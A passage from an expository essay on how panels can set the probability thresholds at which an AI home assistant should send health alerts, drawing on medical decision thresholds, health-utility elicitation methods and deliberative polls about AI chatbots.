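Critics had already challenged the size of the effect. *Fact-free gun policy?*, a reply to Kahan and Braman's earlier work on guns, accepts that people sometimes credit or dismiss evidence according to their values. But Kahan and Braman's measures of cultural attitudes, together with respondents' social, religious and regional backgrounds, explained only 8% of the variation in attitudes to gun control. The reply adds that this kind of analysis could not show how much facts matter. Other critics, as the cultural-cognition side recounts in *Modeling Facts,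 Culture, and Cognition in the Gun Debate*, suggested that values themselves must come from facts that people encounter.

Neither reply is a complete defense of the panel. The unexplained 92% includes measurement error and everything else the surveys missed, so it can't all be attributed to facts. Even if experience shapes people's values over a lifetime, an afternoon's discussion is unlikely to change them. The better reason for optimism is that few people treat their views on an old woman's health as part of their identity. A question about the harm done by cameras in private homes might divide a panel much more along political lines.

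Later work by Kahan's group suggests whom to ask. The researchers gave judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public problems in interpreting statutes. The public's answers varied with their cultural values, but those of the judges and the 217 lawyers did not. The 284 law students showed only slightly less bias than the public, which suggests that practice matters as well as schooling. On contested issues such as marijuana legalisation, however, the judges' views also varied with their values. By analogy, a nurse's training should help her read symptoms impartially, but we have no reason to expect it to help her predict whether families will misuse the data. Researchers are not generally immune to bias either. In *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, MacCoun (1998) reviewed work on bias in how people interpret evidence, and noted that critics had questioned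 the objectivity of his own discipline, psychology, as a whole.

### When the forecasts do not converge

Sometimes a panel is still split after discussing the evidence and estimating again. Half the members might put the chance of illness at about 20% and the other half at about 60%. If the organiser declared the midpoint, 40%, to be the agreed forecast, hardly anyone would believe it. Members who privately rejected it might keep using their own figures, which would distort their switching points.

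It is better to collect verdicts under each forecast. When the dispute is about the probability of illness, this takes no extra work, because the switching points already show how each member would judge at any probability. The five members in the earlier example would approve from 5%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%.

| Approves of an alert from | If illness is 20% likely | If illness is 60% likely |
|---|---|---|
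| 5% | Approves | Approves |
| 10% | Approves | Approves |
| 30% | Disapproves | Approves |
| 60% | Disapproves | Approves |
| 90% | Disapproves | Disapproves |

Two members approve under the lower forecast and four under the higher one. The compromise of 40% would have produced three approvals, which matches neither forecast. The dispute affects only two of the five verdicts, because the members at 5% and 10% want the alert under both forecasts and the member at 90% opposes it under both. If all five switching points had been below 20%, the panel could have left the argument about symptoms unresolved.

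Disputes about other parts of the forecast take more work. If some members expect the relative to arrive within the hour and others expect him the next morning, everyone has to give two switching points, one for each assumption. Three disputed assumptions with two versions each make eight combinations, which is too many to ask anyone to judge carefully. The organiser should first find out which assumptions would change someone's verdict and ask only about those.

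A split of this kind also helps the developer decide where to spend money. Following up with earlier users who had the same symptoms could settle whether 20% or 60% is more accurate, but it would not change the mind of the member whose threshold is 90%.

### Who writes the briefing

Every member reads the same briefing, which gives whoever writes it a lot of power over the estimates. A mistake in the briefing pushes all the estimates in the same direction. The range stays narrow and the second round goes smoothly, so nobody could tell from the record that anything is wrong.

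Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, are unusually frank about this power in describing a citizen jury they helped to run. About 20 residents of Brussels considered a hypothetical AI system that would decide who gets electricity during a shortage. The jury met for three eight-hour sessions and spent about a third of the process learning. Jurors heard from expert witnesses and took home a folder of reading. An outside organisation recruited the jurors and witnesses, but it agreed the jury's question, the scenario and the choice of witnesses with the researchers, whose wider project concerned the design of such energy systems. Pop Stefanija and Heyman call choosing what went into the folder somewhat arbitrary.

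The framing also ruled out certain answers. The organisers drew on an approach called guidance ethics, which looks for good ways to bring a technology into society and excludes the question of whether to use it at all. The jury could rank households and set conditions on the system, but the method discouraged it from concluding that no AI should ration power. Similarly, a home-assistant briefing that offers only "alert" and "stay silent" omits the options of asking the user again or not fitting the sensors, so members can't forecast the effects of either.

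The Brussels jurors also wrote utopian or dystopian short stories about life with the system, which the organisers illustrated with an image generator. Writing stories is a good way to fill the list of outcomes, since it brings up possibilities that an engineer would miss. It is riskier before estimating probabilities, because a vivid picture of a woman collapsed on her kitchen floor may make the event seem more likely than it is. An organiser who uses stories should finish them and then present any available figures on how often such things happen before the private estimates begin.

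An outside body can recruit the panel, as in Brussels, but this solves only part of the problem if the developer still approves the question and the witnesses. The developer could also let a critic of the product, such as a privacy group, write part of the briefing, and let panel members call a witness of their own. Publishing the briefing alongside the switching points would let outsiders check which facts the panel had and rerun the exercise with different ones.

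## Finding the point where approval turns to disapproval

Once the forecast is settled, or recorded in two versions if the panel stayed split, each member gives a switching point. The organiser can then use a little algebra to work out, from a figure such as 20%, how bad that member considers a needless alert compared with how good a justified one is.

### From a percentage to a ratio

Let p be the probability that the user is ill. If she is ill, an alert is better than silence by some amount b, which already allows for the privacy she loses. If she is well, an alert is worse than silence by some amount c. A member who weighs outcomes by their probabilities approves of the alert when

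p × b ≥ (1 − p) × c

The two sides are equal at the switching point, p*. Solving for it gives

p* = c / (b + c), and therefore c / b = p* / (1 − p*)

| Switching point | c / b | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | A needless alert is a quarter as bad as a justified one is good |
| 0.5 | 1 | A needless alert is as bad as a justified one is good |
| 0.8 | 4 | A needless alert is four times as bad as a justified one is good |

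The answer gives only the ratio, so a member who cares strongly about both privacy and health can have the same switching point as one who cares only mildly about both.

Percentages also make some members look more alike than they are. Moving the switching point from 50% to 55% raises the ratio from 1 to about 1.2, but moving it from 5% to 10% more than doubles the ratio. In the earlier example, the five members' switching points ran from 5% to 90%, so their ratios run from about 0.05 to 9. The most reluctant member's ratio is 171 times that of the least reluctant member.

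The formula comes from medicine, where it gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) credit it to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer and note that doctors have not used it widely. Lawyers reason similarly about criminal trials. The jurist William Blackstone held that acquitting ten guilty people is better than convicting one innocent person. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a juror should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* notes that theorists have put the criminal standard at about 90% on this basis.

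Many people find it easier to think in whole numbers than in probabilities. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, suggest asking a urologist how many biopsies he would do at most to find one aggressive prostate cancer. If he says 10, he accepts nine needless biopsies for each cancer found, and his threshold is 10%. If he says 20, it is 5%. The organiser could ask how many alerts a member would accept at most to get one justified alert, and an answer of five would mean a threshold of 20%. The question should be about users who all look exactly like this one. Otherwise a member might think of the average over all alerts, in which obvious emergencies offset many doubtful cases.

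Vickers and colleagues also show how to tell whether a disagreement about thresholds matters. In their invented study of 100 men, 25 have aggressive cancer. Doctors can biopsy all 100, or only the 72 who test positive for a new marker, of whom 22 have the cancer. Using the marker spares 25 healthy men a biopsy but misses three cancers. Biopsying everyone is better only for thresholds below about 11%. A developer who compared two versions of the assistant's illness detector this way might find that one is better for everyone with a switching point above 11%. The difference between the members at 30% and 60% would then not affect which version to use.

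### When the ratio is wrong

Suppose a member marks 20% but privately thinks the real chance of illness is half of whatever the organiser states. She then approves of an alert at what she believes is a 10% chance. Her true ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, but the developer will calculate 0.25 from the stated 20% and think she minds needless alerts more than twice as much as she does.

Private beliefs about the alert's effect also distort the ratio. In the panel's forecast, an alert raises an ill user's chance of timely treatment by 30 percentage points. If timely treatment has value v and, for simplicity, we ignore an ill user's loss of privacy, b is 0.3v. A switching point of 20% then means that a needless alert is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 times as bad as timely treatment is good. If the member instead expects a gain of 60 points because she pictures the relative next door, the correct figure is 0.15.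 The organiser can catch some of this distortion by asking members afterwards what chances they had in mind.

The formula also requires b and c to stay the same as p changes, but they may not. A user who has looked unwell for two days will probably forgive a needless alert more readily than one who seemed fine. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a medical version of the problem. Doctors diagnose a new blood clot only when a scan finds one, so the disease is the same event that treatment should prevent. If they use clots to define both the probability of disease and the harm it does, they count the clots twice. The paper's remedy is to treat the patient's predisposition as certain and look for a threshold in the risk of another clot. For the same reason, a panel should define "ill" as having a condition such as an infection or a stroke, not as "will come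 to harm unless somebody visits".

This calculation assumes that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) draws on arguments that a rational agent need not follow expected utility theory, the standard theory behind this kind of calculation. A member may say 5% because she wants to rule out the worst outcome however unlikely it is, so her answer doesn't necessarily mean that she considers the benefit of a justified alert exactly 19 times the harm of a needless one. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors' actual thresholds often differ from the calculated ones, and that researchers have built other versions of the model around regret. The organiser should therefore treat the ratio as a summary of one answer and check it against the member's answers to other cases.

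Finally, the calculation allows for only two actions. A member for whom b is 4 and c is 1 has a switching point at 20%. But the assistant could also ask the user how she feels and send an alert only if the reply is worrying. Suppose the annoyance of being asked counts as 0.1, and asking leads to an alert for 70% of ill users and 10% of well ones. Asking is then better than silence once the chance of illness passes 7%, and an immediate alert is better than asking once it passes 38%, so the member has two switching points instead of one at 20%. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two similar thresholds for medicine, one between doing nothing and testing, and another between testing and treating straight away.

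### Lists, staircases and scattered cases

The simplest way to find a switching point is an ordered list. The member sees rows that run from a 1% chance of illness to a 99% chance and marks each one "approve", "disapprove" or "unsure". Health researchers have used such lists for years. In *Deriving health state utilities for the numerical pain rating scale*, each row compared ten years in pain with a shorter life in full health, and the shorter life increased by half a year per row. Respondents marked each row with a tick, a cross or a question mark, and the researchers took a midpoint as the exact value.

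The rows need to be closer together near 0% and 100%, where a small change in the switching point changes the ratio a lot. If a list goes up in steps of ten points from zero, members who switch at 1% and at 9% give identical answers, although the first considers a justified alert 99 times as good as a needless one is bad, and the second about 10 times. A list for the home assistant could use 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 80%, 90%, 95%, 98% and 99%. It is also more honest to record that a member switches somewhere between 10% and 20% than to record 15%.

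A staircase takes fewer questions because each answer determines the next question. *Health utilities in cancer patients* describes an online survey in which the software lengthens or shortens the period of healthy life on offer after every choice. For the home assistant, the staircase could start at 50%. A member whose true switching point is 30% approves, so the next case is 25%, where he disapproves. He then approves at 38% and 31% and disapproves at 28%. After these five answers, the organiser knows that he switches between 28% and 31%.

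An early mistake can make the final answer wrong. If the same member misreads the opening question and disapproves at 50%, every later question falls between 50% and 100%, and his recorded switching point ends up at about 52%. Members can also see where the questions are heading and may start aiming for a number they think sounds reasonable. Asking again about one case well above the final answer and one well below it would catch most mistakes. Mixing in questions about other situations makes the pattern harder to see.

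The most thorough method is to scatter perhaps 20 cases with different probabilities among other questions, in random order, and fit a curve to the answers. The usual choice is the logistic curve, an S-shape that gives the chance of approval at each probability of illness:

chance of approval = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(p − p*)))

At p* the chance of approval is 50%, and k sets how steeply the curve rises there. Suppose two members both have a switching point of 30%, with p measured in percentage points. The first, with a k of 0.2, approves 12% of the time when illness is 20% likely and 88% of the time when it is 40% likely. For the second, with a k of 0.05, the figures are 38% and 62%. A list or a staircase could easily give both members the same switching point, but the developer should trust the second member's 30% much less.

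A shallow slope may come from carelessness or real ambivalence, and the curve alone doesn't show which. The organiser also has to fit each member's curve separately. If five people each have a sharp boundary but in different places, a single curve fitted to all of them will be shallow, like the curve of one person who wavers.

Researchers studying mock jurors have used a version of this method that also accounts for jurors' private beliefs. Each juror estimates how likely the defendant is to be guilty and then gives a verdict, and the researchers fit the curve to the jurors' own estimates instead of a probability stated in the case. Panel members could likewise estimate the probability of illness before giving their judgments. Vanderbilt University's *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains* describes a project on what laypeople count as enough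 evidence, both under legal standards and by their own intuition.

### Varying two things at once

Each switching point applies to one set of circumstances. If the relative lived further away, an alert would help less, and most members would presumably approve of it only at a higher probability of illness. Varying both the probability of illness and how much the alert helps gives a line of switching points separating approval from disapproval.

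The formula predicts the shape of that line. Consider the member who judges a needless alert to be 0.075 times as bad as timely treatment is good. If an alert raises an ill user's chance of timely treatment by 30 points, she switches at 20%. She should switch at 43% if the alert raises that chance by only 10 points, and at 11% if it raises it by 60. A full grid with ten levels of each quantity would need 100 answers from her. Using a staircase to find her switching point at three levels of effect takes about 15, and the organiser can then draw the line through those three points.

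The organiser can also use the line to test the formula. If she gives roughly 43%, 20% and 11%, a single ratio accounts for all her answers. If her answers follow another pattern, the organiser should keep the line as she drew it rather than fit a ratio to it.

Sometimes only the person concerned can supply the second quantity. Earlier threshold models in medicine used either the doctor's estimate of the probability of disease or the patient's own valuation of her current health, and *Two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* covers both. For the home assistant, the equivalent of the patient's valuation would be how much each user minds the intrusion, which the developer could ask her when she sets up the device.

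### Decades of practice in health

Health economists have far more experience with switching points than anyone in AI. They need a number for how good or bad it is to live with a condition so that a health service can compare a hip operation with a heart drug. The scale runs from 0 (dead) to 1 (full health).

In the standard gamble, a person chooses between living with a health condition for certain and a gamble that brings either full health or death. The interviewer varies the odds until the person is indifferent between the two. As *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* explains, if this happens when the chance of full health is 0.8, the condition has a value of 0.8. In the time trade-off, the person chooses between, say, ten years with frequent headaches and a shorter life in full health. If seven healthy years seem just as good, the value is 0.7. Balázs and Brodszky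 (2026) say that researchers use the time trade-off more often than other direct measures.

In theory the two methods measure the same thing, so their results should match. In *The time horizon matters*, Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015) had the same 101 people in London use both methods to value three descriptions of hip arthritis. Participants did each task once with a period of ten years and once with roughly the number of years they expected to live.

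| Arthritis | Gamble, 10 years | Time trade-off, 10 years | Gamble, expected life | Time trade-off, expected life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Moderate | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Severe | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The methods' averages are reassuringly close, never differing by more than 0.07, and they put the three conditions in the same order. In an earlier phase of the study, though, the people who valued moderate arthritis over both periods averaged 0.85 on one ten-year task and 0.76 on the other, a gap of 0.09. Similar averages also don't show that each person gave similar answers to both tasks. It is also hard to know how literally to take the numbers. A value of 0.77 for moderate arthritis means accepting a 23% risk of death to be rid of it, and few people would have an operation with that risk.

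The standard gamble usually gives higher values than the time trade-off, partly because people have feelings about what they are giving up. *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations* points out that a person's attitude to risk affects her answers to a gamble, and her preference for the present over the future affects how readily she gives up later years. The home-assistant question varies a probability, so attitudes to risk are likely to distort its answers too. Two members who weigh privacy and health in exactly the same way may switch at different points because one dislikes uncertainty more.

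Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2020), in *What is it going to be, TTO or SG?*, compared the time trade-off with the standard gamble by having 119 students do both and then asking which of the resulting values better reflected their views. The students favoured the time trade-off, especially for severe conditions, and when given the chance to change their values, they lowered them on average. This doesn't prove that the time trade-off is more accurate, because the students' opinion of their own numbers is another judgement. But a panel organiser could easily use the same idea by telling a member that her 20% means accepting four needless alerts for each justified one, and letting her change it.

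Thresholds measured in different ways can disagree much more than this. In one experiment on reasonable doubt, three ways of measuring people's conviction thresholds gave uncorrelated results. All three predicted verdicts about equally well, so a developer who had used only one would have seen no sign of a problem.

### What choice experiments measure

In a choice experiment, people choose between options that differ in several ways at once, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature counts. Like ordinary preference data, the choices give only relative values, with no zero point. The English study in *Valuing health‐related quality of life* therefore also used the time trade-off, which tied each condition to the fixed points of 0 and 1. *Head-to-head comparison of health-state values derived by a probabilistic choice model* cites correlations of 0.79 to 0.86 between the results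 of the two methods. The methods thus tend to order the conditions similarly, but one set of values could still be systematically higher than the other.

People who rank options similarly can also make very different trade-offs. *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?* compared two groups of patients with healthy people. The three groups ranked the conditions in much the same way, but their time trade-off values differed widely. The study suggests that measurement methods explain most of the differences others have found between patients and healthy people. Another possibility is that patients and healthy people agree about which conditions are worse but disagree about how much life they would give up to avoid them, which a ranking would not show.

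The best-known choice experiment about AI is the Moral Machine, a website on which Edmond Awad and his colleagues collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. They published the results in 2018. Visitors saw a driverless car with failed brakes and picked which of two groups it should spare. The groups differed in features such as size, age, species and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. For each feature, the researchers calculated how much it raised a group's chance of being spared, averaged over the other features. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

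These figures describe a crowd of volunteers and don't give any individual's exchange rate. The deaths in each scenario were also certain, so nobody can tell from the data how likely a collision would have to be before a person wanted the car to swerve. Visitors had to pick one group even if they thought the car should ignore the difference. In a 2020 paper, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added an option to treat the two groups equally, and most participants chose it for characteristics such as gender.

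### Answers that do not fit

Some members switch more than once. One might disapprove of an alert at 5%, approve at 30% and disapprove again at 90%. She may think that at 90% the assistant should call an ambulance instead of a nephew, in which case both boundaries are real. The organiser should ask her about the pattern before deleting it, and treat it as noise only if she can't explain it or wants to correct it.

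The range of options offered can also affect the answers. Some time trade-off studies add healthy years before the illness, known as lead time, so that respondents can rate a condition as worse than death by giving up those years as well. *The effects of lead time and visual aids in TTO valuation* compared ten years of lead time with five, each followed by ten years of illness. The average value over all conditions was 0.35 with the longer lead time and 0.43 with the shorter one. Some difference is almost inevitable, because the lowest possible value is −1 with ten years of lead time and −0.5 with five. The evidence is thin, since only one of the ten conditions differed significantly when tested individually. Similar choices arise throughout such a task. In *Time trade-off*, Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013) review the variants researchers have used and note, where they can, which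 raise values and which lower them.

A list for the home assistant that stopped at 50% would have the same problem, because the members at 60% and 90% could not express their views. A list should therefore cover the whole range. Even then, members may drift towards the middle rows or towards an arbitrary number they have just seen. To find out how much the layout affects their answers, the organiser could give half the panel a list with most rows below 30% and the other half a list with most rows above 30%.

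People may also ignore quantities that ought to matter. In an American survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A panel member does something similar if she answers 20% regardless of whether the alert raises the chance of timely treatment by 10, 30 or 60 points. Her implied ratio of harm to benefit varies sixfold across the three cases. She may have a good reason, such as believing that families have a right to know about a likely illness even if they can do nothing. If she has none, her 20% probably reflects a general attitude to alerts, and the developer should not calculate anything from it.

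### Refusing to trade

Some members will not name a switching point. One might hold that the assistant may never message anybody without the user's prior consent, however ill the user seems. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "sacred values" for values that people refuse to weigh against money or other ordinary goods. In an experiment that he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on saving a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of the administrator if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy. When he had to choose between two boys' lives, they thought better of him for taking his time.

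People can object to making a comparison at all, depending on what they think is being compared. Panel members who would readily weigh the user's privacy against her health may be offended if asked to weigh her privacy against the cost of a nurse's visit. The organiser should keep money out of the question unless the decision involves it.

Recording a refusal as 99% treats it as a demand for near-certainty, which misrepresents a member who insists on consent. A member at 99% would approve of an alert if the sensors showed the user unconscious on the floor, but a member who insists on consent would not. The number is also arbitrary, and changing it slightly can greatly change the panel's average. A switching point of 99% implies a ratio of 99, and one of 99.9% implies a ratio of 999. If four members of the panel are at 5%, 10%, 30% and 60% and the fifth refuses, coding the refusal as 99% gives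 an average ratio of about 20, while coding it as 99.9% gives about 200.

Health researchers face this problem in reverse. Some people won't shorten their lives at all to get rid of a mild condition, and *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations* suggests that they may see their remaining years as too precious to trade for a small improvement. The usual calculation then gives ten years out of ten, or a value of 1, which means that the condition does no harm, even though they may only have meant that they won't trade away any of their life.

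Leaving such people out also biases the results. In the first phase of their study, Matza and colleagues gave no score to participants who considered a condition worse than death, so only 26 of 35 had a value for severe arthritis in the comparison of time periods. The average on the ten-year time trade-off was 0.50. In the second phase, they scored such answers as negative values, and the average was 0.39. The two phases had different participants, so the change in scoring may not explain the whole gap, but excluding the people who dislike a condition most is bound to raise its average score.

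A refusal therefore needs its own entry in the record, with the member's reason. "Never without consent" is a rule the developer could adopt by asking for consent during device setup. A member who says "I don't believe the sensors can tell" is disputing the forecast, and one who says "this questionnaire is absurd" has given no view on alerts. The same applies to refusals from members who would always send the alert.

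A member who answers "unsure" at 30% may consider the options exactly equal, or she may be unable to compare them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticises attempts to represent values as a single number because some values may be incommensurable, meaning they share no common scale. If the member considers the options equal, a small change should settle the matter, so she ought to approve at 32%. If she is still unsure at 40%, the organiser should record a band with a lower and an upper edge.

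### AI tools that ask for limits

A few tools for AI developers already separate firm limits from things people are willing to trade. Gradient Institute's *AI Impact Control Panel* helps decision-makers choose between versions of a system. The user supplies the versions and their measured performance. For the home assistant, the versions might be illness detectors, each listed with the share of illnesses it misses and the number of needless alerts it sends per month.

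Decision-makers first rule out versions that are obviously unacceptable. They then answer a series of questions from the software to find the version they like best among those left, and the software records the questions and answers. Gradient Institute says the questions cover acceptable ranges, the relative importance of different objectives and the desirability of different outcomes, and adapt to earlier answers to avoid overwhelming people.

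This design can handle some refusals, because a person who won't accept more than two needless alerts a month can set that as a limit instead of inventing a very large weight. But people may set limits before they see what those limits rule out. A cap of two needless alerts might exclude a detector that sends three but misses half as many illnesses as those within the cap. The code is alpha software, an early stage of development, according to the project's own page. The tool is for people who run a system and has no procedure for a panel.

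*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of boundary with actual annotators. A language model breaks a question into a tree of decisions. For a request to an AI assistant, the tree starts with what the person is trying to accomplish, then covers what could go wrong if the assistant helped, and then whether and how it should answer. Each path ends in a different answer, and the trees for such requests had 394 answers on average.

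Five computer science graduate students each picked a request that annotators were known to disagree about, such as how to cheat in an exam. They ranked four ready-made answers from best to worst, which took about ten minutes, and wrote down how an assistant should respond. Then they spent about 35 minutes marking paths through the tree as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable, and revised what they had written. Two changed their ideal answer. Two still wanted the assistant to refuse but added a reason or an offer of help, and one kept the same answer and added three considerations. Three became more confident in their views, and two became less confident.

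In one case, the request was for help with a blog post claiming that cow urine conquers cancer. A student noticed that a single flawed assumption early in the tree had led to a whole set of mediocre or unacceptable answers, and asked whether everything below that point could be marked as bad. Ranking only the finished answers, without the paths that led to them, would have shown that some were worse than others but not where they went wrong.

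The study had only five participants, all from one university, so it can show only that people are able to use such a tool. The ranking always came first and took much less time, so some of the revisions may have come from another half-hour of thought. Because a language model wrote the options, the annotators could judge only the possibilities it had included. The marks do not give switching points, because no quantity varied along the paths.

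Members could also use the labels to show their switching points, by marking both actions at each probability of illness. One member might find an alert unacceptable below 15%, acceptable from 15% and ideal from 50%, and consider silence acceptable up to 40%. Between 15% and 40% she would accept either action, which a plain choice between the two would not reveal. If another member objects to alerts below 35%, the assistant could stay silent until the probability reaches 35% without doing anything the first member finds unacceptable. If a member marks both actions unacceptable at some probability, the developer would know to look for a third option.

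## What discussion does to the judgements

After members mark their switching points alone, the organiser can let them discuss the case and mark again. Suppose the member at 90% drops to 60%. He may have learned a new fact, such as that the relative has a key and lives ten minutes away. Another member may have given him a reason he had not considered, perhaps that her own mother lay on the floor all night because nobody called. He may have felt awkward about being so far from everyone else. Or he may have given in because it was late and one member had talked for most of the hour.

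When a panel member changes a rating during discussion, the new number is the same whatever the reason for the change. A developer should prefer it to the old one if the member learned something or heard a good reason, but not if he gave in to pressure or tiredness.

### Focus groups on chatbot replies

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind asked people from four communities in the United States what they found inappropriate in a chatbot's replies. They recruited 12 women, 9 Latina/o/x participants, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians, who met online in eight groups of four to six, each drawn from a single community.

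Experts on abuse aimed at each community supplied themes, and the researchers had one chatbot provoke another into conversations about those themes. The researchers then kept the conversations that seemed neither plainly harmless nor very toxic. Each participant first rated six to nine of these alone, on a seven-point scale from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate", and wrote why. A professional moderator then led a 90-minute video discussion. After talking about each conversation, participants rated it again without seeing each other's ratings.

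In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a PhD scholarship. The chatbot says the user is probably eligible, then takes this back after learning that the user has worked as a software engineer for five years. A participant objected that the chatbot was jumping to conclusions from very little information.

Two of the researchers turned such remarks into 38 rules. Ten concern impartiality, which did not appear in the published rules for Claude and Llama 2. Only five concern avoiding harm, a much smaller share than in the developers' rules, probably partly because the researchers had left out the most toxic conversations.

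Having people rate privately before and after the discussion is a good design, because it records how each person's judgement changed without the others watching. However, the main article reports the rules but not how far the ratings moved. The study also had no comparison group that rated the conversations twice without discussing them.

### Deliberative Polling and the Meta forum

Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, works on a much larger scale.

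1. A representative sample answers a survey before seeing any material.
2. Participants read a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal.
3. They discuss the proposals in small moderated groups and agree on questions for a panel of experts with competing views.
4. They hear the experts' answers, then take the survey again privately.

Nobody asks the groups for a verdict. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 of these polls, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026).

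In October 2023, Meta sponsored a forum on AI chatbots, which is described in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and found 5,476 who were interested. The organisers invited 3,974 of them to a weekend of online discussion, and 1,545 took part. The other 1,502 interested people were a control group that received the two surveys but did not join the discussion, and 1,108 of them completed both surveys.

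BIT, a behavioural research company that helped run the forum, wrote educational material for the participants, and an advisory committee checked the briefings. Participants met in 166 small groups, according to CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, a summary by the Stanford centre that houses the lab. Software moderated the video calls by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who had not spoken and stepping in when someone was rude.

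One of the larger shifts was on a privacy proposal that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service, even without telling them.

| Country | Opposed before | Opposed after |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 43% | 57% |
| Germany | 49% | 62% |
| Spain | 36% | 47% |
| United States | 36% | 52% |

Opposition rose in all four countries, although each deliberated separately. Some of the new opposition probably came from people who started with no opinion. In the United States, opposition rose by 16.1 percentage points, while support fell by 9.7 points and "do not know" answers fell by 6.5.

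Other views also changed a good deal. The share who wanted a chatbot to say it was a bot in every reply fell from 34% to 19% in the United States and from 22% to 6% in Spain, and less frequent reminders became more popular. Some views hardly changed, such as Germans' support for letting chatbots use people's online activity with their permission, which was 58.6% before the forum and 58.4% after.

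Participants may have learned from more than the briefing. The share of Americans who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two surveys, so some people probably formed their views by trying a chatbot.

Discussion does not always push opinions about AI in the same direction. In the 2023 forum, agreement that chatbots will make people feel less lonely rose in Germany, Spain and the United States. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that it fell in a later forum, held in October 2024 with about 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The two forums involved different countries and discussed different kinds of AI, so the results don't contradict each other.

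Other organisations have since used the method for questions about AI. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a forum that Meta and companies including Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal ran in November 2025 with 503 people in India and the United States. A month earlier, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab had polled 202 Americans and another 52 people from Colorado about regulating algorithms that make decisions about consumers. It compared both samples with control groups, according to its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

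### Answering twice without discussing

Studies without a control group can easily overstate the effect of discussion. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) compared deliberators with controls in the 2023 forum and in a 2022 Meta forum on the metaverse, which had 6,342 deliberators and 6,101 controls in 32 countries.

The controls' answers converged just from answering the survey twice. On the typical question in 2023, the variance of answers fell by 5.8% among the controls and 9.3% among the deliberators. In 2022, it fell by 6.8% among the controls and only 4.0% among the deliberators. A developer who saw only the deliberators' answers in 2023 would have credited discussion with the whole 9.3% fall, although a fall more than half as large occurred without discussion.

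Extreme opinions also softened in both groups. Some softening is expected even without discussion, because someone who answers 10 out of 10 can only stay there or come down, and part of any extreme answer is chance. Goyal and colleagues measured how strongly a high first answer predicted a later fall, and a low one a later rise. In 2023 the correlation was 0.53 among the controls and 0.56 among the deliberators, so discussion added very little to the softening.

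The clearest effect of discussion was on who agreed with whom. A person who supports a proposal more strongly than someone else before the forum may support it less strongly than them afterwards. Goyal and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of people that keep their order minus the share that swap. On the typical question in 2023, tau was 0.385 for the controls and 0.327 for the deliberators, so about 31% of pairs swapped among the controls and 34% among the deliberators. Tau was lower for the deliberators on 41 of the 44 questions, so the difference is probably real, though small.

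Goyal and colleagues suggest that this reshuffling is a sign of genuine reconsideration, because people who all drift towards the average keep their order. That is true if everyone drifts towards the same average, but different discussion groups may have different averages. Suppose one participant starts at 6 in a group that averages 4, and another starts at 5 in a group that averages 8. If each moves halfway to their group's average, they end at 5 and 6.5, so conformity alone reverses their order. Careless answers at the end of a long weekend would also reshuffle people.

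The controls are also an imperfect comparison. About 74% of them finished, but only 39% of the people invited to the discussions took part, so the deliberators were probably keener than the controls. Because the controls received no briefing, the comparison also cannot separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion.

Results without a control are harder still to interpret. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a December 2024 workshop on AI regulation by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public-consultation project. Average support for governments preventing AI from reinforcing stereotypes rose from −0.17 to 0.69, which is probably too large a change to be explained by voting twice. But an index of consensus rose only from 0.41 to 0.43, meaning the standard deviation fell from about 1.44 to 1.33, and repetition might account for much of that.

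*DeliberationBench* already uses the opinion changes in four American deliberative polls, including the American part of the 2023 Meta forum, as a standard for assessing how language models influence people's opinions. This standard will include some of the effect of being asked the same questions twice unless researchers first subtract the changes found in control groups.

### The Habermas Machine

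In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a format in which participants never speak to each other. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. A typical round had five participants and lasted about 15 minutes.

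1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks the drafts that do best in a simulated election.
3. Members rank these drafts, and each privately writes a critique of the winner.
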